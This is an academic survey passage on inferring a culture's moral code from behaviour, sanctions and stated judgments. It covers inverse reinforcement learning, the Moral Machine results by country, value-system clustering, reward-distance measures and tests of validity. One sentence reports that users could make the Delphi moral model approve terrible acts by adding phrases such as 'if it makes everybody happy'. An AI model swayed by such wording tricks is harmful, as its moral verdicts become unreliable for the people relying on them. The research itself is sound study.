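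This calculation treats the fishermen's wishes as independent. If the lagoon is full of crocodiles, all ten have the same private reason to stay out, so their staying out is no longer evidence of a rule. The model can separate what people share from what they don't, but it can't distinguish a shared conviction from a shared danger or a shared fear of punishment.

A norm inferred from conduct also need not be its cause. Kasenberg and colleagues relate their method of learning norms from behaviour to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which predicts an agent's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. They likewise attribute a norm to an agent even if it has no such norm in mind, as with the reward-maximising demonstrators in their grid test. This is a sensible way to predict behaviour, but because it can find norms in agents that have none, finding one in a village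 doesn't prove that the villagers accept it.

### Blame, apology and punishment

How people react when someone breaks a rule is often better evidence than how often they keep it. Clara and her brother David both visit their father two evenings in seven. Clara apologises when she misses a visit and thinks worse of David for missing his. David sees nothing to apologise for. IRL would infer the same reward for both from their visits, but their reactions suggest that only Clara thinks visiting is a duty. Philosophers trying to define morality have often proposed guilt or the reproach of one's neighbours as marks of a moral rule, but none of these proposals has won general agreement.

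An apology can still be insincere, and blaming someone takes little effort. Punishment is more convincing evidence of what people hold right when the punisher has to give something up to inflict it. Joseph Henrich and colleagues measured this kind of punishment in 15 societies in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006). In one game, a bystander watched someone divide a sum of money with another person, and could give up some of their own money to reduce the divider's. People in every society were willing to punish to some degree, and more so as the division became less equal. How much they punished varied a great deal between societies, and altruism tended to be greater where punishment was more common.

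The bystander's payment is also conduct, so a program could learn a reward for it. That reward would describe how someone responds to other people's acts, which is closer to a moral standard than a record of their own acts. It would also pass Gert and Gert's test more often, since the man who empties other people's traps might well pay to punish another thief.

But punishers have mixed motives too. They may want to seem upright, or they may expect to be punished themselves if they let an offence pass. In a group with pluralistic ignorance, people could enforce a rule that most of them privately reject. Sanctions therefore show which rules a group upholds, but not how many members believe in them. The absence of sanctions also proves little, since some social norms, as Bicchieri notes, are not enforced at all.

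### Learning from what people say

Asking people for judgments avoids many of these problems. They can say whether an act they have never seen would be wrong, whether it would still be wrong if an authority allowed it, and whether they themselves do what they think is right. Oliveira and colleagues mention Delphi as an example of this approach. Delphi is a language model that Liwei Jiang and colleagues released in 2021 and described more fully in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. They trained it on about 1.7 million judgments of briefly described everyday situations, and it responds to a new description with a verdict such as "it's wrong" or "it's okay".

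Delphi could cover far more of morality than a cooking game because it judged sentences, which can describe a promise, a lie or a funeral. But small changes in wording could also alter its verdicts. Soon after its release, users found that adding a phrase such as "if it makes everybody happy" could make it approve of terrible acts. The judgments it learned from came largely from people in the United States, so it was a poor guide to what other cultures hold right.

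Later research hasn't settled what such systems should learn. According to Gert and Gert's *The Definition of Morality*, studies of morality in language technology have multiplied but still lack widely shared benchmarks, because there is no widely shared definition of morality. They cite a 2023 survey by Karina Vida and colleagues, who examined nearly 100 papers and found that many didn't make clear whether they were describing people's moral views or recommending views people should hold.

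The wording of a question also determines which of the four facts an answer reveals. People answer "Is this wrong?" with their own view and "Would people here think this is wrong?" with a normative expectation. In the follow-up calls in Riyadh, men who had received no information guessed on average that 44% of their neighbours would agree that women should be allowed to work outside the home. If a company had hired such men to label what their community accepts, many would probably have labelled women working outside the home as unacceptable, although 87% of the men in the study approved of it. A language model trained on public statements could make the same mistake, because people may keep an opinion to themselves when they think others reject it.

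People's own judgments aren't always reliable either. Bicchieri describes a study in Oregon in the early 1970s in which every landlord interviewed said he would rent to an unmarried couple, but on average they thought only half of other landlords would. She presents this as a case of people misjudging others, but some of the landlords may have described themselves too favourably, and their estimate of other landlords may have been closer to the truth. We can't tell from the answers alone which explanation is right. A list experiment could help, and so could sending unmarried couples to ask for a flat.

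Judgments also show little about how much people would give up for what they approve of. If 90% of villagers say it is right to share food with strangers, we don't know whether they would share a tenth of their catch or half. We can learn something about that from their conduct, if we have other evidence of why they share.

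## From individuals to a culture

Recordings and answers come from individuals, so an analyst must combine them to learn a culture's moral code. Members of a culture disagree, and each method of combining their data assumes something different about what the disagreement means.

### Pooling everyone's behaviour

The simplest method is to treat all the recordings as if one person had produced them. Ziebart and colleagues did this with their taxi drivers, and Oliveira and colleagues did it separately for each of their two samples. The method works well if people differ only slightly.

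Suppose half the people in a village each share their food in 90% of encounters, which gives sharing a reward of ln(0.9/0.1) = +2.20. The other half each share in 10%, which gives −2.20. The pooled rate is 50%, so the pooled reward is 0. That reward describes a villager with no preference about sharing, although every villager has one.

The pooled reward also makes poor predictions. If a good harvest raises the reward of sharing by 1 for everyone, the pooled model predicts that the sharing rate will rise from 50% to 73%. But half the people would share 96% of the time and the other half 23%, so the overall rate would be 60%. An extra unit of reward moves people with firm views less than it moves undecided people.

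An average can still be a reasonable basis for a decision that binds everyone. If the village must adopt a single rule, both halves might tolerate one that lies between their views. But that rule would be a compromise between two codes, and calling it the village's code would attribute to the villagers a view none of them holds.

Pooling also gives the most influence to whoever appears most often. If ten fishermen make half the recorded trips in a village of 100, they determine half the result. In the cooking game, participants who picked up onions quickly contributed more traces than slower participants. An analyst can correct this by giving each person the same total weight, if the recordings show who did what.

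### Like-minded teachers

Pooling is easier to defend if everyone has roughly the same values. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, worked out what it achieves in that case. They assume that there is one underlying set of weights, $w^*$, and that person $i$ acts on a slightly altered copy of it:

$$w_i = w^* + \eta_i$$

The deviations $\eta_i$ are independent draws from the same distribution. Each person follows the best policy for their own weights, and the program receives one trajectory of $L$ steps from each of $n$ people.

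The researchers compare the program with a simple benchmark, the *uniform mixture*, which picks one of the people at random and copies that person throughout. Suppose the program finds a policy whose feature totals closely match the average of the recordings, as maximum entropy IRL does. Their theorem states that, judged by $w^*$, this policy earns within $\varepsilon$ of what the mixture earns, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, if

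$$n \ge \frac{72\,d\,\ln(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2} \quad\text{and}\quad L \ge \log_{1/\gamma}\frac{3\sqrt{d}}{(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon},$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $\gamma$ the discount factor. With five features, a discount factor of 0.9 and a 5% risk of failure, getting within 1 unit of the mixture takes about 133,000 people and 40 steps from each. For comparison, no policy in that setting can earn more than about 22 units. Far fewer people may be enough in practice, because the theorem covers the worst case.

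This part of the result holds whatever people's weights are. A further theorem, that the mixture itself does nearly as well as the best policy for $w^*$, depends on people being like-minded. The expected shortfall can grow in proportion to the number of features, and adding more people doesn't remove it, because the mixture always includes some people whose own weights lead them to act badly by the shared standard.

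Noothigattu and colleagues proved that a cleverer program can't always do better, after spending a long time trying to prove that it could. Their example has three options. In moral terms, suppose villagers can use spare fish to feed strangers, to help their crew, or to do some of each. The shared code weighs care and loyalty equally and favours the mixed plan. However, villagers who lean towards care feed the strangers, and those who lean towards loyalty help the crew, so their choices may split equally among the three options. The researchers show that a different shared code, with a different best option, can produce the same split, so no program could tell the two codes apart, even with unlimited recordings.

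In less extreme cases, a program can still identify what the shared code recommends, even if few people do it. The researchers simulated 500 people who each made one choice, with deviations from the shared code that followed a bell curve. Their algorithm usually identified the best option, even in some settings where it was the least popular of the three options. This result will appeal to anyone who thinks a culture's ideals are better than its conduct, but it depends heavily on the assumed shape of the deviations.

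The researchers justify the idea of a shared code with an analogy from the philosopher John Rawls. Speakers of a language share a grammar but make mistakes because of distraction or poor memory, and people may similarly share moral rules that they follow imperfectly. The analogy is plausible when someone forgets a promise, but not when people disagree on principle. The formula also fits the village with two opposed halves, giving a shared code of 0 and a deviation of 2.20 for everyone. Under that code every act is equally good, so the guarantee is true but uninformative.

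The researchers also acknowledge that a program may behave badly if the people in the recordings it learns from don't have values centred on a reasonable moral system. Someone therefore has to choose those people carefully.

### Individual weights drawn from a group

In 2017, Max Kleiman-Weiner, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed a theory that treats moral differences as more than mistakes. On this theory, people acquire abstract moral principles by observing others and interacting with them, and they choose by weighing concepts such as kinship and reciprocity. Their individual preferences in turn shape the norms of their group. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, expressed part of this theory as a *hierarchical* model, in which each person's weights come from a distribution that belongs to the group:

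$$w_i \sim \mathrm{Normal}(w^g, \Sigma^g)$$

Here $w^g$ is the vector of the group's average weights. The matrix $\Sigma^g$ describes how much members disagree about each feature and which weights tend to vary together. For example, someone who weights babies highly probably weights pregnant women highly too.

Kim and colleagues' model has a common centre and individual deviations, as the model of like-minded teachers does. But Kim and colleagues regard the deviations as people's own moral principles, and their program estimates them.

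Data about the group helps the model estimate a person's weights when there is little evidence about that person. Suppose the villagers' weights on fairness average 0.5, with a variance of 1. Ana's few recorded choices suggest a weight of 2.0, with an error variance of 1. The model then estimates her weight at 1.25, halfway between the two. With four times as many choices, the error variance falls to 0.25 and the model's estimate rises to 1.7. Pulling the estimate toward the average is sensible if Ana is a typical villager with a few unusual choices on record, but if she is a dissenter, the model understates her dissent until it has seen enough of her choices.

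Kim and colleagues tested their model on answers from the Moral Machine website, where each session presents 13 dilemmas. In each dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes have failed, and the respondent decides who will die. The researchers first described the characters by 18 features, such as being old or being a doctor, and estimated weights for 99 people in Denmark.

The next test used 10,000 respondents from the whole website. The model learned from the first eight answers of 4 to 128 people at a time and predicted each person's other five. Its accuracy rose as the number of people grew. A version that treated every respondent separately didn't improve with more people, because it learned nothing about one person from the others. Versions that gave everybody the same weights were less accurate than the full model.

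This is good evidence that moral judgments have a common pattern with individual variations, but not that the pattern is cultural. The researchers treated each random sample as a single group, even though the website had respondents in more than 180 countries. A test of culture would compare this grouping with one by country.

They also call the average $w^g$ the "group norm", but it covers only what members themselves value, and a norm in Bicchieri's sense must also include what they expect of one another. In the village with two opposed halves, the average would again be 0. The large variance would show that people disagree, but a bell curve peaks at its average, so the model would still treat indifference to sharing as a newcomer's most likely attitude, even though nobody in the village is indifferent.

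### The Moral Machine's results by country

The Moral Machine is probably the largest source of data on how people in different countries weigh several moral considerations. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Edmond Awad and colleagues, 2018) reports the main results, based on 40 million decisions in ten languages from people in 233 countries and territories. According to MIT News, 130 of these supplied at least 100 responses, and 491,921 respondents gave details such as their age, income and religious views. These characteristics made little difference to moral preferences, which varied more between groups of countries.

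The study measured nine preferences. *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* lists them from strongest to weakest:

1. sparing humans over animals
2. sparing more lives over fewer
3. sparing the young over the old
4. sparing people who obey the law over those who break it
5. sparing people of high social status over those of low status
6. sparing people of healthy weight over those who are overweight
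7. sparing women over men
8. sparing pedestrians over passengers
9. letting the car continue on its course instead of swerving

*Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) explains that the strength of each preference is a difference between two probabilities. For example, if respondents spared young characters 75% of the time and old ones 25%, the preference for the young would be 0.5. A larger weight in a reward function would produce a larger difference, but the differences aren't the weights themselves.

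The researchers found three clusters of countries. The Western cluster covers roughly North America, Europe and the Commonwealth, and the Eastern cluster covers much of Asia. The Southern cluster consists of Central and South America and some territories once under French leadership. Respondents in the Western cluster were much more likely to strongly prefer saving more lives.

*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) uses the experiment's published scores for four countries:

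| Preference | USA | China | Japan | Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lives over fewer | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Young over old | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| Higher status over lower | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.63 |

The scale runs from 0 for the weakest preference among 117 countries to 1 for the strongest, so Japan's 0.00 doesn't mean that Japanese respondents were indifferent to the number of deaths. People all over the world shared the nine preferences, but the strength of those preferences varied by country. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar result from 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. The pattern of responses was the same in every country, but its strength varied substantially.

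### What the country scores measure

The Moral Machine recorded what people said a car should do, not what they did themselves. Each dilemma ended after one choice, so the data don't show people making promises, taking turns or doing favours. Respondents chose to visit the website, so they may not be typical of their countries.

A country's score can reflect more than its morals. A separate survey, *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, found that Japanese respondents gave pedestrians much higher priority than British respondents did, which is consistent with the Moral Machine. The paper suggests that this difference may come from communitarian values, news coverage of accidents involving elderly drivers, or lower car ownership.

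The format of the dilemmas also matters, because each offered exactly two outcomes and no way to say that status or sex should not count. Someone with that view could express it only by ignoring those features over many dilemmas. Analysts have also chosen different features from the same data. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* scored 51,122 respondents by how closely their answers followed several ethical theories, and left out status, sex and fitness because the theories don't distinguish people on those grounds. A code recovered that way couldn't include a preference for high-status people, even if respondents had one.

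Simple weights may also miss how features combine. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) started with a model that adds up the value of the characters on each side of the road. The researchers then added principles, such as a penalty for crossing illegally, and used a machine learning model to look for patterns that the simpler models missed. For instance, people might blame an adult but not a child for crossing on a red light, which a fixed penalty for crossing illegally could not express.

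The 2026 study of robots applies the country scores, which come from choices about who dies in a car accident, to dilemmas in which a robot's decision is serious but not fatal. The scores may not transfer, because people who would save the young from a car might still want a robot to serve the old first.

Another recent use of the data avoids averaging. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which options a society should permit, rather than which one is best. Each voter ranks the options and says which ones are acceptable. The researchers propose three reasons for ruling an option out: too few voters accept it, it imposes a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better option exists.

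For minorities, they adapt a rule by the economist Hervé Moulin. A group can block an option if all its members find it unacceptable and prefer a large enough share of the other options. The smaller the group, the larger that share must be. In a village of 100 people with ten options, a group of 30 could block an option if they all found it unacceptable and preferred at least eight of the others. In five datasets, methods that did not guarantee one of the three protections in theory also violated it in practice.

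This approach suits the permissions in a moral code. In the village with two opposed halves, sharing and keeping would both meet a threshold of 50% support, so the village would permit both. That describes the village better than a reward of 0 does. But if each country counts as a single voter, the method hides the minorities within each country, who may need protection most.

### Sorting people into groups by their values

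Instead of starting with countries, a program can look for groups in the data. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* defines the value system of a society as one shared grounding, a set of value systems with different weights, and an assignment of each person to one of those systems. There can be as few as one value system or as many as there are people. Besides coherence, which measures how often people agree with the shared grounding, two measures describe how good the result is:

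- *Representativeness* is how often a person's assigned value system correctly predicts which of two options they prefer overall, averaged over people.
- *Conciseness* is the share of choices on which the two most similar value systems disagree.

More groups usually make the result more representative but less concise. The program gives priority to coherence, and then looks for a high value of

$$\frac{\text{conciseness}}{1-\text{representativeness}} .$$

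The researchers tested this on a Swiss survey in which 388 people each made nine choices between two train routes. The routes differed in travel time, cost, number of changes and the interval between trains. The data came from real people, but recorded their stated choices rather than observed journeys.

The survey didn't ask about values. The researchers assumed that people cared about comfort and about saving time and money, and defined a route as more comfortable if it had fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28% of cases where one route had fewer changes but the other had more frequent trains, the program could treat either as more comfortable.

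With a single value system, the program predicted 80.7% of choices and put almost all the weight on comfort, possibly because it had this freedom to define it. Two groups gave the best ratio but predicted only 81.5%, so the researchers preferred three, which predicted 84.5%. These are the averages over ten runs:

| Main value | People | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort | Choices predicted |
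|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

Conciseness is 0.429 in the paper's table, while the text reports that value systems disagree on 46.1% of choices. The groups clearly differ on either figure.

Some of the improvement from 80.7% to 84.5% could come from having more groups to choose from. The program assigns people to whichever group fits their nine choices best, and the researchers describe no test on choices left out of the training. If someone answered by tossing a coin, one value system would predict half of their answers on average, but the best of three unrelated ones would predict about 64%.

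The purpose of people's trips, which the program didn't use, provides better evidence. Business travellers made up 23% of the group that valued time, compared with 9% of the whole sample. Shoppers made up 16% of the group that valued low cost, compared with 8% overall. The first group had about 20 business travellers where one would expect eight, but the second had only about six shoppers where one would expect three.

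These patterns also suggest that the groups could differ in the purpose of their trips rather than in their values. An employer often pays for a business trip, so the same traveller may choose the fast train for work and the cheap one for leisure. The program would put that person in whichever group matched the trip in the survey.

A more serious doubt comes from a comparison in the paper's supplement, where a neural network with a single reward for everyone and no named values predicted 96.4% of choices. The researchers conclude that people's preferences are more complex than a weighted sum of simple values. The network may have memorised some of the choices, but if its accuracy is genuine, much of the apparent disagreement between travellers came from the weighted-sum model being too simple. The trade-off was that the network's internal components matched the named values no better than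 chance.

### Simulated societies

In 2026, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues extended the method to decisions that unfold over time. They tested it in simulation, where they knew the true value systems. One society had 15 firefighters, three for each of five value systems. The program found four groups in 80% of runs and five in the rest. It predicted 96.8% of preferences in comparisons it hadn't seen during training.

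The other society had 28 agents driving cars on a grid, with 14 ways of weighing safety, comfort and reaching the destination. The program found between four and six groups and predicted 90.8% of preferences. Finding fewer groups than value systems isn't necessarily a failure, because some of the true value systems were similar and a summary should be brief. But the number of groups doesn't show how many moral outlooks a society contains.

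A high average can also hide poor predictions for a minority. If a program predicts 97% of the preferences of 95 villagers and 40% of the preferences of the other five, its representativeness is 94%. Choosing at random would predict those five villagers' preferences better. Reporting the lowest score for any person or known minority would reveal the problem.

### Do people mean the same thing by a value?

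Both studies rely on a near-consensus about what each value means, which a multicultural society may lack. Coherence should reveal a lack of consensus, but only if people themselves have compared options by how well they promote each value. In the train study, the researchers created those comparisons from the features of the routes, so the program's perfect coherence of 1 shows that it learned their definitions, not that the travellers agreed with them. In the simulations, every agent shared one grounding by design.

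Even with real answers, coherence is a poor way to detect small groups. Suppose 90% of villagers think fairness means equal shares and 10% think it means shares in proportion to work, and the two meanings conflict in 40% of comparisons. A grounding based on equal shares agrees with the majority every time and with the minority 60% of the time, so its coherence is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96, which looks like a consensus. If the village were evenly divided, coherence couldn't exceed 0.8, and the disagreement would be much easier to notice.

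The program will then misjudge the minority's weights. It may conclude that they care little about fairness, although they care about it as much as everyone else. The researchers suggest letting each group have its own grounding as future work. The weights would then no longer be directly comparable, so an analyst would have to compare what the groups do in particular situations.

### Who belongs to the culture

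All these methods need someone to decide whose behaviour counts. Suppose an island has 50 people in the north, of whom 45 favour equal shares, and 50 in the south, of whom 15 do. Across the island, 60% favour equal shares, but in the south only 30% do. Whether equal shares are part of a southerner's culture depends on where the analyst draws the line between cultures, which can't be determined from data about sharing.

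Researchers have defined cultural groups in different ways. Oliveira and colleagues used the identity that participants reported, and "Latino" covers people whose families come from many countries. The Moral Machine used the approximate location of each respondent's device, so a Mexican student in Tokyo counts as a respondent from Japan. It also grouped countries into broader clusters. The Eastern cluster includes both Japan and Saudi Arabia, according to a summary by the security company Sophos (2018), but similar answers about car accidents are weak evidence that two countries share one moral culture.

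Sorting people by their values doesn't solve the problem either. Members agree with one another because the program grouped them that way, and they may never have met. The 88 train travellers who wanted to save time aren't a culture. To find one, an analyst would also need to know whom people learn from, whose opinion they care about and which group they think they belong to.

The choice has practical consequences for migrants. *The Relativistic Car* contrasts moral relativism, which holds that an act can be right for members of one culture and wrong for members of another, with universalism, which holds that it is right or wrong for both. A designer who wants a machine to follow each person's culture has to decide which culture a migrant belongs to. A hierarchical model could treat a migrant's weights as a blend of two groups' weights. But if she shares freely with relatives at home and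 follows her colleagues' stricter habits at work, the blend would be wrong in both places, and the model would need to know which setting she is in.

Dissenters pose a different problem. A woman who rejects her village's rule about veils still belongs to the village, and she may know the rule better than anyone because she has been punished for breaking it. Leaving her out would make the village look more united than it is, but averaging in her conduct would make the rule look weaker, even though her neighbours enforce it as strictly as ever. An analyst can avoid both errors by recording what she accepts separately from what she says others demand of her.

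### Codes that change during the recordings

A culture's code can also change while a program is learning it. Suppose the rate of sharing in a village rises steadily from 30% to 70% over ten years. Pooling all ten years gives a rate of 50% and an estimated reward of 0, but the villagers' current reward for sharing is +0.85. Using only the last year's recordings would remove most of this error, but with a tenth of the data, the margin of error would be about three times as wide.

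The rate of sharing could rise without anyone changing their mind, if a generation that shares more replaces one that shares less. It could also rise because food has become more plentiful. Following the same people over time and recording how much food they have would help distinguish these explanations.

Learning a culture's moral code can change it. In Riyadh, telling men how many of their neighbours approved of women working changed what some of them did. Publishing a learned code would give people the same kind of information, whether or not it was accurate. If a village relied on an AI system that followed the code, later recordings of the villagers would partly reflect the system's influence. A program retrained on those recordings could misclassify the villagers' adjustment to the system as a moral conviction.

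## Testing a recovered code against the culture

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues could check their method because they had programmed the simulated firefighters and drivers and so knew the true weights. The approach is still common. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) scores learned weights by their distance from the true weights, and proves that weights with a total error of 0.05 can lower a decision-maker's utility by at most 0.10. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) compares how the learned and true functions rank a set of trajectories. Nobody knows a culture's true reward function, so an analyst can't make either comparison for one.

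### Measuring the distance between reward functions

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC, a measure that compares two reward functions without training an agent on either. It first removes differences due to potential-based shaping. It then takes the correlation $\rho$ between the rewards the two functions give to a wide range of possible steps, and converts it to a distance, $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The distance is 0 if one function is a rescaled or shaped copy of the other, and 1 if they are exact opposites. Suppose an agent can reach three outcomes with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, but the program has learned 2, 0 and 1. The agent heads for the first outcome either way, so its conduct looks perfect. But the correlation is only 0.5, and so is the distance, because the other two rewards are swapped. If the best outcome became unavailable,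 the agent would choose the worst. According to *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022), one weakness of EPIC is that it uses the learned function's values for steps unlike those in its training data, where they may be inaccurate.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a family of measures that also use the probabilities of each action's possible results. A STARC measure removes shaping, averages each action's reward over those results, rescales the functions and measures the distance between them. The distance is zero exactly when both functions rank all policies in the same order, and a small distance guarantees that an agent using one function loses little reward as measured by the other. Across 49,152 pairs of random reward functions in small simulated environments, STARC distances had a correlation of 0.856 with the reward an agent lost, compared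 with 0.778 for EPIC. In a simulated robot arm, the estimated distances ranked four reward functions correctly but were too large. The estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 instead of 0.

Both measures compare a learned reward function with the true one. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that the true function is rarely available outside benchmarks and suggest two substitutes. The first is a reference function built from a large set of human data. If the reference lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the truth, a learned function at distance $\delta$ from the reference lies within $\delta + \varepsilon$ of the truth, but nobody knows $\varepsilon$ for a culture. The second is to learn many functions with different methods or data and trust the largest cluster. This works if the methods make different mistakes. If they all assume that people who kept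 their food chose to keep it, they will all misjudge a community that fails to notice hunger, and their agreement will be misleading.

The measures also leave out distinctions that a moral description needs. Two reward functions fitted Ben's promises equally well, one treating promise-keeping as a kindness and the other as a duty. They differ only by shaping, so the distance between them would be zero under both EPIC and STARC.

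### Predicting what people do

The culture's true reward function is unknown, so an analyst has to test the recovered code against other evidence about the culture. The weakest test worth running is whether the code predicts the behaviour of people left out of the training data. The analyst should leave out all of a person's choices, since a program trained on nine of Ana's choices may predict the tenth from her habits rather than from the culture's code.

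Suppose we train one program on community A, whose members share food in 30% of encounters, and another on community B, whose members share in 10%. We then test both on 100 new encounters in A, of which 30 end in sharing. The reward learned from A gives this record a probability about 4.7 million times as high as the reward learned from B does. If the two had done equally well, we could reject the claim that the programs had learned a difference between the communities. But a simple table of sharing rates would also pass this test, and so would a reward function that attributes refusals to meanness when hunger caused them.

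Predicting behaviour in a new task is a harder test, because a table of rates can't be used to predict it. The prediction should also be specific enough to be wrong. Anyone who expects Latino Americans to be more collectivist would guess, without training a program, that they donate more money. The reward functions that Oliveira and colleagues carried over to "Keep or Donate" imply more specifically that people will give to a partner who is about to run out of money but won't care about evening out two comfortable balances. If people keep giving until the balances are equal, the functions are wrong about what people value, even if Latino Americans do donate more.

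### Do games show how people behave elsewhere?

Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran economic games in 15 small-scale societies, including foragers, herders and farmers, and reported the results in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (2005). In the *ultimatum game*, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the sum among the Machiguenga of Peru to more than half among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Offers tended to be higher in societies where people traded more in markets and depended more on cooperation to make a living. Individuals' wealth, age and sex didn't consistently explain how they played.

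The games therefore reflected something about how each society lived, but not necessarily its moral values. A hunter who regularly divides a whale among a large crew may offer half in the game out of habit.

The link to a particular custom is clearer among the Orma, who herd cattle in Kenya. They played a *public goods game*, in which each player decides how much money to put in a common pot, and the experimenter increases the pot and divides it equally. The players recognised it as *harambee*, a custom in which households contribute to a shared project such as a school or a road, and named it the harambee game. They contributed 58% of their money on average, and a quarter of them gave everything.

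This is good evidence that people bring a custom into a game that resembles it. But a program given only the contributions couldn't tell whether the Orma are generous in general or just take harambee seriously, so it would have little basis for predicting what they give on other occasions.

In *The influence of cultural framing on play in the trust game* (2007), the Maasai study that Oliveira and colleagues cite, the anthropologist Lee Cronk tested how naming such a custom affects play. In the trust game, the first player sends some money to the second, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to return. Some Maasai men in Kenya played with no description of the game, and others were first told that it was an *osotua* game. Osotua is a lasting bond between people who help each other when one of them is in need. The men who heard the word sent less, returned less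 and expected less back.

A reward function fitted to those amounts would make the men look less generous and less trusting. But the word had reminded them of a serious obligation to give when someone is in need and to hold back at other times. The rules of the game were the same with and without the word, so a program could learn the difference only if its inputs recorded what kind of occasion the players thought it was.

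In *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games* (2019), Matteo Galizzi and Daniel Navarro-Martinez tested whether individuals' choices in games predict their behavior elsewhere. The same participants played several games about sharing, trust and cooperation, later received ordinary requests, such as to help carry boxes, lend a phone or give to charity, and also reported how they had behaved in the past. Their choices in the games explained little of their responses to the requests or their reported past behavior.

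Part of the weakness may come from observing each person only once or twice. Suppose the true correlation between generosity in a game and helpfulness outside it is 0.5. If repeating the game gives results that correlate at 0.5 with the first ones, and repeating the request gives a correlation of 0.3, we would expect to observe only

$$0.5 \times \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.3} \approx 0.19 .$$

Averaging over many people reduces this noise, which may be one reason games distinguish societies better than individuals. A reward function learned from a game might therefore describe a group's average tendency fairly well but be useless for judging any one member.

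### Is it a moral value at all?

A measure can predict conduct well and still capture something other than what it is named for. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measure captures what its users say it measures. To assess it, psychologists check whether the measure agrees with other measures of the same thing and differs from measures of other things.

If a program learns a large weight on helping for a group, the group's members should tend to say that helping is right and, in interviews, give reasons such as need or fairness. If people with a higher learned reward for helping approve of it no more than others do, the reward may predict what they do, but it doesn't describe a standard they accept. A survey should ask about approval and normative expectations separately, because the two differed in Riyadh. Surveys take a lot of work, but an analyst needs only a sample of people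 to check the result.

Checking the code against sanctions is a stronger test, especially if people have to give something up to punish a rule-breaker. In the invented village where people paint their boats blue and stay out of the lagoon, a program might give both habits large weights. An analyst could then record how villagers react when someone breaks each one. If neighbours joke about a red boat but refuse to speak to anyone who has fished in the lagoon, we should reject the claim that a large weight marks a moral rule. Comparing the weights with the severity of the reactions would also show whether the code ranks the habits correctly.

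The measure must also be distinct from non-moral traits, such as patience and skill. Skill is an obvious concern in the cooking game. Although everyone completed a tutorial, half the participants delivered soup or helped more than ten times over the three rounds, while about a tenth did so fewer than four times. The published measure divides onions shared by soups delivered, so a player who shares one onion scores 0.25 after delivering four soups but 1 after delivering only one. A group with less gaming experience could therefore look more generous.

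The recordings used to train the agents start when a participant picks up an onion, so they don't have this problem, but a beginner might still put an onion on the bridge by mistake. A practice round played alone would measure each participant's speed. If speed accounted for the difference between the groups, the learned reward would partly measure gaming experience.

### Does the measure mean the same thing in both groups?

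To compare two groups, we also need *measurement invariance*, the property that Atari and colleagues checked in their moral questionnaire. People with the same level of a trait should get the same score on average, whichever group they belong to. A simple model of a score $x$ is

$$x = \tau_g + \lambda_g\,\eta + e,$$

where $\eta$ is the person's level of the trait, $\lambda_g$ is how strongly the score responds to it in group $g$, $\tau_g$ is the score at a trait level of zero and $e$ is random error. If $\lambda$ is the same in both groups, we can compare how the trait relates to other things in each. To compare the groups' averages, we also need $\tau$ to be the same.

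Suppose Latino and White participants in the cooking game were equally altruistic, with $\eta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.2$ in both groups. If $\tau$ were 0.14 for Latino participants and 0.04 for White participants, their average scores would match the published figures of 0.24 and 0.14. The difference in $\tau$ might come from something trivial, such as how people interpret the partner's call for help. We have no evidence of this, but a single game can't rule it out. With several tasks, an analyst could check whether one difference in altruism explains the gaps in all of them. A gap that appears in only one task probably has another cause.

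Some researchers put survey questions about cultural values to language models, which could provide an easy check on a recovered code if the answers were reliable. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested the reliability of such answers in *Randomness, Not Representation*. The models' apparent values changed with the format of the questions. A model's closeness to a culture on some topics didn't predict its closeness on others, and instructions to answer from a particular culture's perspective had erratic effects. Newer models may be more consistent, but anyone who uses such a survey needs to repeat it in several formats. The same problem could affect questionnaires that test whether an AI system has learned a culture's code, because a good score may reflect the format of the questions.

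### Finding shared answers without an answer key

Anthropologists faced a similar problem when people in a community gave them conflicting answers about its customs. *Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) showed how to estimate the shared answers and each person's knowledge of them at the same time. The University of Manchester's *cultural consensus analysis* compares this to recovering a test's lost answer key from the answers of the people who know most.

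The method assumes that everyone has the same underlying set of correct answers, that people answer independently, and that the questions are equally difficult. Person $i$ knows any given answer with probability $D_i$, called their *competence*, and otherwise guesses. Two people who know a lot will therefore often agree. For yes-or-no questions, if two people give matching answers a proportion $M_{ij}$ of the time, then

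$$2M_{ij} - 1 = D_i D_j .$$

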